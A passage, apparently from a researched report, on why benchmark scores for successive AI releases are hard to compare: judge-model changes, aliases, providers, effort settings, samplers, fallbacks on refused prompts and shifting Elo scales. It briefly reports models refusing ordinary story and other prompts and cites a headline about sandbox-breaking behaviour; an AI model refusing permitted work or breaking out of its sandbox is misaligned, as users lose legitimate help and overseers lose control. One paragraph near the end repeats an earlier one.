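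When the new version of each judge replaced the old one, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this is noise, because even the same judge picks a somewhat different group each time. Beyond that noise, the version change added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's top group changed the most overall, but the new version had the largest effect for Gemma.

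A correction factor can only fix a constant shift in scores. If the old judge gave two reports a 6 and the new judge gives one a 5 and the other a 7, no formula that converts old scores into new ones can produce both results. Zhang and Yang fitted a linear conversion for Qwen and Gemma. It accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores moved, though for Qwen it corrected most of the shift in the average.

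Zhang and Yang also tested whether newer judges are stricter, as is commonly believed. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but the new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. Testers therefore can't tell from a judge's release date whether scores will rise or fall.

Commercial models can shift much further. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had them review papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as an acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of a 60-paper subset, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

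Running the same version again changed the accept-or-reject decision on between 0 and 5 papers. In the largest case, two of 24 papers went from reject to accept and three went the other way, so the share accepted changed by only 4 points. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't make the versions agree. In that test, the two Opus versions differed by 79 points in the share they accepted.

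To find what caused the drop, Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's written critiques. The newer version's critiques alone lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked these weaknesses against the papers and found that more than 80% of each version's were supported.

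The newer Opus may therefore read more thoroughly, so part of the shift may be an improvement in the judge. But human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of their initial ICLR reviews. By that standard, the older version was much too generous and the newer one is somewhat too harsh.

A newer judge is not always more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7, on sets of answers with known labels. None of the nine comparisons between neighboring releases showed a significant change in accuracy. Among Qwen3 models, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on a deliberately tricky test from 46% to 62%, but further increases in size helped less and inconsistently. The best judge also differed between datasets. Replacing a judge can therefore make new scores incomparable with older ones without making the new scores more accurate.

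### Levels move more than clear rankings

When RubricAtlas's second judge graded the same 989 reports, it gave scores 8.0 points lower on average but ranked the ten agents in nearly the same order. The table shows four of the agents.

| Model behind the agent | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge | GPT-6 Luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
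| MiniMax M3 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

Claude scores well above Kimi with either judge. But if a different judge had graded each model, Kimi could have scored 50.5 and Claude 50.6, and they would have looked equally good.

Of the 45 pairs of agents, only three changed order between the judges. All three pairs came from the agents ranked third to seventh, which were within 1.5 points of one another. None of the 28 pairs that the DeepSeek judge put more than two points apart changed order.

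The rankings in RubricAtlas stayed stable because it ranks agents by their average over 98 tasks, so disagreements about single reports mostly cancel out. Zhang and Yang found large reshuffling, but they ranked individual proposals. CompareDR shows the same effect of averaging. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked four research systems identically on average over 20 questions, while their rankings within a single question had an average correlation of 0.80.

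Averaging doesn't cancel an error that a judge makes repeatedly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same four systems, its scores were 4.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's on average. LongCat, a research system from the Chinese company Meituan, moved from third place to first, even though GPT-5.5 had scored OpenAI's system 15 points higher than LongCat on the full set of 40 questions.

Gemini's position bias may explain this. With GPT-5.5 as judge, LongCat's reports scored 33 for readability and OpenAI's scored 77. On readability, Gemini often preferred whichever report came first, so LongCat's greatest weakness would have counted for less.

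A large lead will usually survive a change of judge if both judges are reliable on that kind of task. Consecutive releases are often only a few points apart, so a change of judge is much more likely to reverse their order.

### How often judges agree with experts

To decide which of two judges is better, testers need human verdicts to compare them with. Patwardhan and colleagues trained GDPval's automated grader to make the same comparison as its human judges. They give each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the expert's work. The agreement between two graders is the average of

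1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Pairs of human experts scored 70.8% on this measure, and the automated grader scored 65.7% against the experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the automated grader's margin over that baseline is at most about three quarters of the experts' margin. Of the 220 public tasks, these figures exclude 12 that the grader often couldn't handle, such as those that require it to search the internet or run software written in languages other than Python.

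CompareDR's judge agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (86%), but that doesn't show it is better than GDPval's judge. The pairs included some that the judge had scored far apart, which are usually easier, and one person reviewed them all. The judge also disagreed with the reviewer on all seven pairs the reviewer called a tie.

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement generally makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human verdicts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of the difference is probably due to ties, because the raw figure excludes answers that humans considered equally good.

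### Separating the judge from the model

If the judge changed between two releases, the difference between their published scores has two parts:

S(new, judge 2) − S(old, judge 1) = [S(new, judge 2) − S(old, judge 2)] + [S(old, judge 2) − S(old, judge 1)]

The first bracket is the gain between releases according to the new judge. The second is the change in score when the new judge grades the same outputs as the old one. Testers can calculate both if they saved the old model's outputs and regrade them with the new judge. If Kimi were the old release and Claude the new one in the RubricAtlas example, the published difference would be 0.1 points, a gain of 6.7 minus a shift of 6.6 caused by the judge.

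Grading both releases with both judges is another check, similar to running both releases in two harnesses. It costs less because the models don't have to do the tasks again. If the gain appears with both judges, the choice between them doesn't explain it. If it appears with only one, experts should read a sample of the outputs.

Regrading can still take a lot of compute for head-to-head leaderboards, because the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added. Wu and colleagues simulated adding a seventh research system to their benchmark. Comparing it with two of the six existing systems on each question, instead of all six, cut the tokens needed for grading by 64% and changed the new system's score by 0.3 points on average.

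Testers can also check a new judge before using it by having it grade a small, fixed set of outputs, called anchors. Zhang and Yang propose a test with about 200 judge calls:

1. If the new judge gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or barely separates good ones from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If it orders the anchors more differently from the old judge than either judge does from itself on a second pass, regrade the old outputs or keep the old judge.
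3. If the order holds but more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, adjust the scores.

When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the test indicated that the scores should be adjusted. The adjustment reduced the share of proposals that one judge passed and the other failed from 33% to 19%, which would still be far too much for measuring a small gain between releases. The anchors also have to resemble the real tasks, because a judge can work on one kind of task and fail on another. Mistral Small 3.2 could tell good code reviews from bad ones but gave nearly every research proposal the same score.

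Panels of judges help less than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B vote with itself, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that combined different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Drawing judges from several developers, as GDPval-AA does, should dilute any one model family's bias but can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

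Providers can also update a hosted judge without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a statistical test for companies that have a judge grade their product continuously. If the scores fall, either the product got worse or the judge became stricter. To tell which, Li adds a set of anchor items that humans have already scored, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them drift away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

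The test works like a series of bets. Let g be the gap between the judge's score and the human score for an anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be the average gap at the start. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each regraded anchor by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

The stake, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often someone checks. The same bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Five grading criteria and two directions give ten bets. The test raises an alarm when the wealth from any bet reaches 100, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

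A separate test monitors the product's own scores. If only that test raises an alarm, Li's method attributes the change to the product. If the test on the anchors also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of outputs afterward, the method attributes the change to the judge.

In simulations with real scores, the method detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. When Li made the judge stricter by changing its prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. A standard significance test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

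The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors instead of 200, and one regraded after every 20 outputs instead of every 5, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product. Even with 200 anchors, it took a median of about 500 outputs to detect the switch between Gemini models on chatbot answers. That is too slow for a single run of a benchmark with 220 tasks, where regrading the saved outputs is simpler. The method suits a leaderboard that adds new releases for months and relies on a judge hosted by another company.

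## Which model was actually tested

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, whether that model is the judge or the one under test. A leaderboard entry such as "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" gives a name and one setting, but the score also depends on the exact version of the model, the servers that ran it, the sampling method, and sometimes a second model that answered part of the test. Any of these can differ between two releases, or between two tests of the same release.

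### Fixed names and moving names

Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model by its ID. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each ID refers to one snapshot with fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and an improved version gets a new ID.

Some shorter names for older Claude models are aliases. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the newest snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the snapshot's own ID ends in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a fixed snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*.

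OpenAI lists a single snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, and its ID has no date, whereas GPT-5 had a dated snapshot. Requests to gpt-5.6 go to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models in that family, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to Google's latest stable Gemini model.

Once a provider retires a fixed snapshot, most testers can no longer run it on a revised benchmark or in a new harness. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, but previews can disappear after about two weeks. The GPT-5 snapshot shuts down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI gave only three months' notice. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 3.5 ten weeks ahead in its *Release Notes*.

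Readers also can't tell from a version number how much of a model is new. A developer can train an existing model further or build a release on a new one, and the launch post may not make clear which it did. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 an upgrade, which could mean either. Both kinds of release can bring a real gain, but readers can't credit the gain to a new underlying model unless they know the release was built on one.

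Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model with different safeguards. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of that model before launch, and it was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

### Changes behind a fixed name

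Anthropic's promise covers a model's weights but not the servers that run it, so the company can change its request router, sampling logic and safety classifiers (programs that screen requests for dangerous content) without changing the model's ID. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause.

Concern about silent model changes goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but critics replied that the March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "composite", whatever the number was, so the model's default answer had changed more than its ability. The two versions were separate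 dated snapshots, and the name "GPT-4" had moved from one to the other.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked for changes that a model's name doesn't reveal. Their *Model Equality Testing* collects many answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same source. For 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't show whether a provider's version is worse.

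### The same weights from different providers

Epoch AI later measured how such differences affect scores. Any company can host an open-weight model, so Epoch ran five of them, including GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 235B, through a range of providers. The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and Epoch averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider. Every model's scores differed between providers, by varying amounts. In this design, two identical copies of a model that scores around 77% would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance.

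Most of the faults Epoch describes had nothing to do with the model's weights. Some providers rejected requests because Epoch exceeded a rate limit. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or enforced a lower limit on output length than they advertised. GPT-OSS needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA properly, so Epoch had to drop providers that didn't allow that many. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort setting when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, GPT-OSS performed the same at all three effort levels.

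Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so part of the spread reflects reliability. It normally resolves all errors before publishing a score on its own leaderboard. Faults like these should do more damage on long tasks. A report that is cut off is missing its conclusion, whereas a cut-off multiple-choice answer affects only one question. An agent may also send hundreds of requests per task. If one request in 1,000 failed permanently, about 22% of tasks with 250 requests would contain at least one failure.

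The providers were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the established Qwen3. Epoch considers this typical because new releases come with bugs that engineers fix over time. But testers want to publish results at launch, when the new model has the most bugs and its predecessor has had months of fixes. The measured gain will then be too small, and a rerun a few months later could show progress when only the servers have changed.

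Hosted models from the big developers may have similar problems at launch, but there is little evidence. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra almost unusable at first because it refused requests, but good after an update.

Testers can use the developer's own API as a reference, but they may not want to send it private questions. Checking a third-party copy directly is hard because, as Epoch notes, the available methods require a correctly configured local copy, knowledge of the provider's software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which not every provider allows.

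### Reasoning effort

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. The difference came entirely from the effort setting, and the highest of the five settings used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. The previous release, Fable 5, scored 62 at max effort. Fable 5.1 scored 4 points higher at max, which is half the range between its own settings.

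Running both releases at max doesn't make the comparison equal, because the setting doesn't fix the amount of thinking. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens at max as Fable 5 did, so some of the 4-point gain may come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning can't explain all of it, though, because Fable 5.1 at xhigh, one level lower, scored 65 at $2.72 per task, while Fable 5 at max scored 62 at $3.14. A price cut accounts for part of the saving, but Artificial Analysis also compared token use. It found that for every model variant that scored above GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, including Fable 5 at max, some setting of Fable 5.1 scored at least as high with no more tokens.

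Fable 5.2's lead over its current rivals also depends on the effort setting. At max, it scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, the highest of any model, but takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on average. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 62 at high effort. His later post on GPT-6.2 Astra reports 62 at xhigh, with the leading models tied at that score. By either account, Fable 5.2's lead disappears below max.

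Fable 5.2's score of 65 isn't directly comparable to Fable 5.1's 66, because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. The firm's newer figures for Fable 5.1 are 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. The highest effort setting therefore doesn't always score best, although a 1-point difference could be chance.

Models also respond differently to extra effort, which can change the gap between them. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard coding tasks, Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% at every level, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card. Fable 5's lead grew from about 6 points at low effort to about 25 at max.

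Plotting each release's score against its tokens or cost at every effort level shows whether the newer model scores higher with the same resources or only when it uses more, which a single pair of scores can't show.

### How the next word is chosen

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and a rule called a sampler picks one. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable. Most samplers first discard the least likely tokens. The common "top-p" rule keeps the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 90%.

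The choice of sampler matters greatly at high temperatures. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested seven samplers on 29 open-weight models. In one test, nine models wrote texts of at least 2,000 words. A text counted as healthy if it didn't get stuck repeating itself and an LLM judge found every sampled passage coherent. At temperature 1, 90% to 93% of the texts were healthy, depending on the sampler. At temperature 2, only 1% were healthy with top-p, compared with 93% with a newer sampler called top-nσ.

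Top-p fails because high temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so the rule has to keep more of them to reach 90%. At one point in a story by Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Top-nσ instead keeps a token if

z_max − z ≤ n × s

where z is the token's raw score before conversion to a probability, z_max is the highest raw score, and s is the standard deviation of all the raw scores. Temperature divides both sides by the same number, so the set of tokens it keeps never changes. Roush and colleagues believe that long texts suffer most because each bad token pushes the model further from normal text, until it can't recover.

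Coding agents showed the same pattern in a test that did not use an LLM judge. On 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three Qwen3.5 models at temperature 2 solved between 46 and 62 with top-nσ and none with top-p.

Few testers run benchmarks at temperature 2, and the samplers scored about the same at the default of 1. The decline in quality over a 16,000-token story was also the same with every sampler at temperature 1, so the choice of sampler doesn't explain why long texts get worse at normal settings. But differences appear not far above the default. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61% to 64% with every sampler up to temperature 1. At 1.3, it scored 51% with top-p and 63% with four other samplers. A drop of that size could easily hide the gain from a new release.

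Two testers with identical settings can also get different results, because programs that run the models can apply those settings in different orders. Three popular programs apply the temperature before discarding tokens, while llama.cpp applies it afterward by default. Roush and colleagues found that discarding tokens first preserved quality for three of the discarding rules that normally collapse at high temperature. They recommend reporting the full sampler configuration, including its order, with every score for an open-weight model.

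### When another model answers

Some scores partly reflect the work of a model other than the one named. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Anthropic's apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while API users got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback to Opus. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the different ways testers handled this.

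Vals AI, a testing firm, published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for refused questions and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied about two fifths of the correct GPQA Diamond answers credited to Fable 5.

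In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks, and the fallback model could take over partway through a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so anyone who read only the answers would have missed it. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The first comparison is closer to Fable 5's own ability, but it leaves out the tasks that the classifier diverted, which were largely scientific.

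Artificial Analysis reports a blended score, which explains labels such as "with fallback" and "Default Fallback" on its leaderboards. If f is the share of tasks that the fallback answers,

blended score = (1 − f) × (main model's score on its tasks) + f × (fallback's score on the rest)

The fallback's effect depends on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index but only 2% of the professional tasks in Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA. For Fable 5.1, the fallback produced about 4% of the index's output tokens. If the fallback answers 4% of tasks and scores 20 points lower on them than the main model would, the blended score drops by 0.8 points.

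The share can also change between releases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. In the example above, that alone would raise the blended score by about 0.4 points. The effect would be negligible on a broad index but could be large on a biology or security benchmark. Customers would benefit, but the higher score would not be evidence of a more capable model. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a blended score can change without a new release.

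Access rules can prevent a test. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than expose its private questions.

### What a score report has to record

The table lists what a later tester would need to know to compare a new release with an old score.

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
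| Exact model ID, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias | An alias may later point to another model |
| Dates of the runs, and whether the copy was a pre-release version | Servers and classifiers change, and the released model may differ |
| Provider and type of API | OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API |
| Effort setting, output tokens and cost | The same setting can mean 1.7 times as many tokens in the next release |
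| Temperature, sampler and the order in which the software applies them | The effect is small at default settings but can be total at high temperatures |
| Fallback policy, share of tasks affected, and the score with refusals counted as failures | A second model may have earned part of the score |
| Failed requests and skipped tasks, and how the tester counted them | Leaving out tasks can raise the average |

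Leaving out tasks can change a score as much as a new release does. Epoch notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 tasks would be 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

Even a complete record can't include server changes that the provider doesn't announce. The best protection is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, through the same provider and with the same settings. If the rerun matches the old model's published score to within run-to-run noise, server changes probably don't explain the new model's gain. If it doesn't match, the rerun score is the better baseline. GPT-5 can be rerun through OpenAI's standard API until December 11, 2026.

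## Successive releases on writing and professional work

Few testers rerun an old model every time a new one appears, so most evidence of progress comes from leaderboards that add each release. A leaderboard can show progress between consecutive releases only if the gap between their scores exceeds the margin of error and the scale stays the same as models are added. Leaderboards for long-form writing rarely meet either condition. Those for professional work are much better, though their maintainers have repeatedly changed the scales.

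### How writing benchmarks score a text

Bai and colleagues introduced LongBench-Write in 2024 together with LongWriter, a family of models trained to write at length. It consists of 120 writing requests, each with a required length of up to 20,000 words. If a request asks for l words and the model writes l′, the length score is

100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if the text is too long

100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) if the text is too short

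A model that writes 5,000 of 10,000 requested words scores 50 for length, and one that writes 20,000 scores 67. GPT-4o grades the quality of the text, and the overall score is the average of the two. If the first model's successor wrote the full 10,000 words at the same quality, its overall score would be 25 points higher. Once models reach the required length, any further gain has to come from GPT-4o's quality score.

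WritingBench (2025) puts less emphasis on length. It has more than a thousand requests from fields such as law, marketing and fiction. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge model grades the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion. LongWeave instead starts with facts or properties that the finished text must have and builds the request and source material around them, so that a program or a model can check the result.

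EQ-Bench, a family of benchmarks for emotional intelligence and creative writing, includes a longform test in which the model plans a novella from a short prompt, revises the plan, and writes eight chapters of about 1,000 words each. A Claude model grades the result against a rubric.

These benchmarks provide little evidence of whether writing improved between, for example, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. No one seems to have published LongBench-Write, WritingBench or LongWeave scores in which one judge graded successive frontier releases from 2025 and 2026. Papers on long-form generation from as late as May 2026 still use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo as baselines. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so researchers can no longer compare it with a current model on a new test.

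EQ-Bench comes closest to a continuous record because its maintainer keeps adding new models. Its other tests have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as their judge. Using the same judge keeps scores on the same scale, but it also means an old model is grading much stronger ones.

### A story leaderboard with error bars

Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark does publish intervals. Each model writes up to 400 short stories that must include a given set of elements, and language models compare the stories two at a time. The lower end of one 2026 ranking shows how finely it separates models:

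| Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | −3.22 | −3.43 to −2.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3.42 | −3.65 to −3.20 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −3.77 | −4.02 to −3.57 |
| Grok 4.20 beta | −5.72 | −5.93 to −5.51 |

MiniMax M2.7 and gpt-oss-120b scored too close together to rank. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 is 0.35, slightly more than the combined margin of 0.32, so it is probably real even though the two intervals overlap. Grok 4.20, a 2026 model from a leading developer, scored far below the rest, including gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025.

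Claude Opus 4.7 declined 53 of the 400 story prompts, or about 13%, and its rating uses only the 347 stories it wrote. Mazur discloses this. Excluding refusals is a reasonable way to measure how well the model writes, but it omits a failure that matters to someone who needs the story. If a model wins 70% of its comparisons and refuses 13% of prompts, counting refusals as losses cuts its win rate to about 61%. That would lower its rating by about 70 Elo points, more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. Under that scoring, a successor that refused less often could gain up to that much without writing any better.

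### Whether an automated judge can recognize good writing

Surge AI has criticized EQ-Bench's shorter Creative Writing test, reporting that its verdicts agreed with those of expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. Surge also says that many leading AI developers have found that EQ-Bench scores correlate negatively with good creative writing.

One of Surge's examples is a prompt for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended the story years after college. Several human judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but EQ-Bench's judge chose the second-ranked model's story.

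CodeSOTA, a site that catalogs benchmarks, describes the test as 32 prompts, each run three times, with measures to reduce the judge's bias toward length and "poetic incoherence". Those measures partly worked on the college story, where the judge preferred Gemini's story on the two criteria about verbosity and poetic overload but the other story on the remaining seven.

Surge sells human evaluation, so it profits if developers distrust automated judges. The experts in its own ranking, Hemingway-bench, also come from its platform. The 43% is the lowest figure Surge found, and a company looking for bad examples will find some. Still, readers can check the examples, and the college story is off topic. Surge's criticism concerns the short test, and it applies to the longform test only to the extent that the Claude judge there favors the same kind of writing.

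Hemingway-bench draws on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers. It ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The writers' judgments are better evidence of prose quality than a language model's ratings, but the benchmark mostly compares competing developers' models from the same few months, so it shows little about how any one developer's models changed.

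### A fixed opponent and a moving scale

GDPval's human-graded version is easier to follow over time, because it compares every model with the same baseline, the work of human professionals. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties. That share was about 12% for GPT-4o, 38.8% for GPT-5, and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5. The standard error of a gain on 220 tasks is about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the 32-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Some of that gain may still come from the settings, which OpenAI chose when it tested its own models. As win rates approach 100%, equal improvements also add fewer points.

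Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA avoids the ceiling by rating models against one another, but it has no fixed opponent. The predicted result of an Elo comparison depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Turning these differences into scores requires assigning a chosen rating to one model, called the anchor.

Changing the anchor changes every rating. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on version 2 of GDPval-AA. On version 2.1, Artificial Analysis rates Opus 5 at 1730 at max effort and Opus 5.5 at 1866. Comparing Opus 5.5's version 2.1 rating with Opus 5's version 2 rating would show a gain of 5 points. When both ratings are from version 2.1, the gain is 136 points, which means Opus 5.5 would win about 69 of every 100 direct comparisons with Opus 5. The contrast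 between these gains assumes that the version 2 rating was also for max effort.

Subtracting 131 points from every version 2 rating wouldn't fix this, because Artificial Analysis also changed how it fits the ratings, which can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. The judges have changed too. The current panel includes Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, months after the leaderboard started.

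In version 2.1, neighboring releases from one developer are often clearly separated. For example, Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 by 136 points, more than four times their combined margin of 32. Models from different developers are harder to separate. The top six entries cover five models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, with Opus 5.5 listed at two effort settings, and their scores range from 1866 to 1830. This 36-point spread is slightly less than the combined margin of the first and sixth entries, so the order of the six could easily change in a rerun. Fable 5.2, the newest of the five models, is sixth.

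Fable 5.2, the newest of the six entries, ranks sixth, 36 points behind the first. That gap is slightly less than the two entries' combined margin of error, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

Reducing the effort setting from max to xhigh lowers scores by 26 points for Fable 5.1, 30 for Opus 5.5, 77 for Fable 5.2 and 96 for Sonnet 5.5.

### What 91 tasks can separate

In June, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark that is closer to office work than GDPval. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. The agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including thousands of emails and Slack messages that sometimes contradict one another, and produce financial models, board presentations or design mock-ups.

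The weeks are simulated only in a limited sense, because every task is a separate run and the agent doesn't see its own earlier work. For later weeks, it may instead receive reference files that are the same for every model. A mistake in week one therefore can't affect the work in week four, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out one of the hardest parts of a long project. Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task on average.

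Judges check each submission against a pass-or-fail rubric and compare it with another model's submission on quality of analysis and on presentation. Artificial Analysis uses one panel of three language models for the rubric and another for the comparisons. One judge from the panel decides each verdict. The same judge always grades a given rubric check, so if it is too strict about one criterion, it is equally strict with both releases.

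Version 1.1 changed only how the ratings are fitted. It uses a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that sometimes pick the wrong side. In its standard form, the chance that a judge prefers model i to model j is

P = η × pᵢⱼ + (1 − η) × (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that i's work is really better and η is the judge's reliability. If η is 0.9 and i is better 80% of the time, the judge will prefer i only 74% of the time. A fit that trusts every verdict turns 74% into a lead of about 182 Elo points. Crowd-BT corrects for the errors and recovers the 80%, which is a lead of 241 points. The order of the models stays the same, but the gap grows by a third, although no model has done anything differently. Gaps measured on version 1 and version 1.1 are therefore not comparable either, even though both versions have the same anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1000.

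Each model attempts each task once. If two models were compared directly on all 91 tasks with no ties, one model would need to win about 55 to 36 for its lead to be significant at the 95% level, a gap of about 74 Elo points. Pooling comparisons with many opponents can lower that threshold, but related tasks raise it. The tasks come from only four projects, about 23 from each. If the gap between two models had a correlation of just 0.05 among tasks in the same project, the 91 tasks would be equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the threshold would rise to about 106 points.

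Some steps between releases are far larger. Opus 4.8 scored about 1356 at the benchmark's launch, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives its successor, Opus 5, a rating of 1720. New entrants may have shifted the ratings somewhat between those dates, but a gap of more than 350 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 90-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is small enough that its significance depends on how closely related the tasks are.

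The benchmark is far from saturated. Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate at launch, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of them. A successor that met every criterion on six tasks would double this score, but chance could easily explain the difference. The combined rating is more informative because it counts partial successes.

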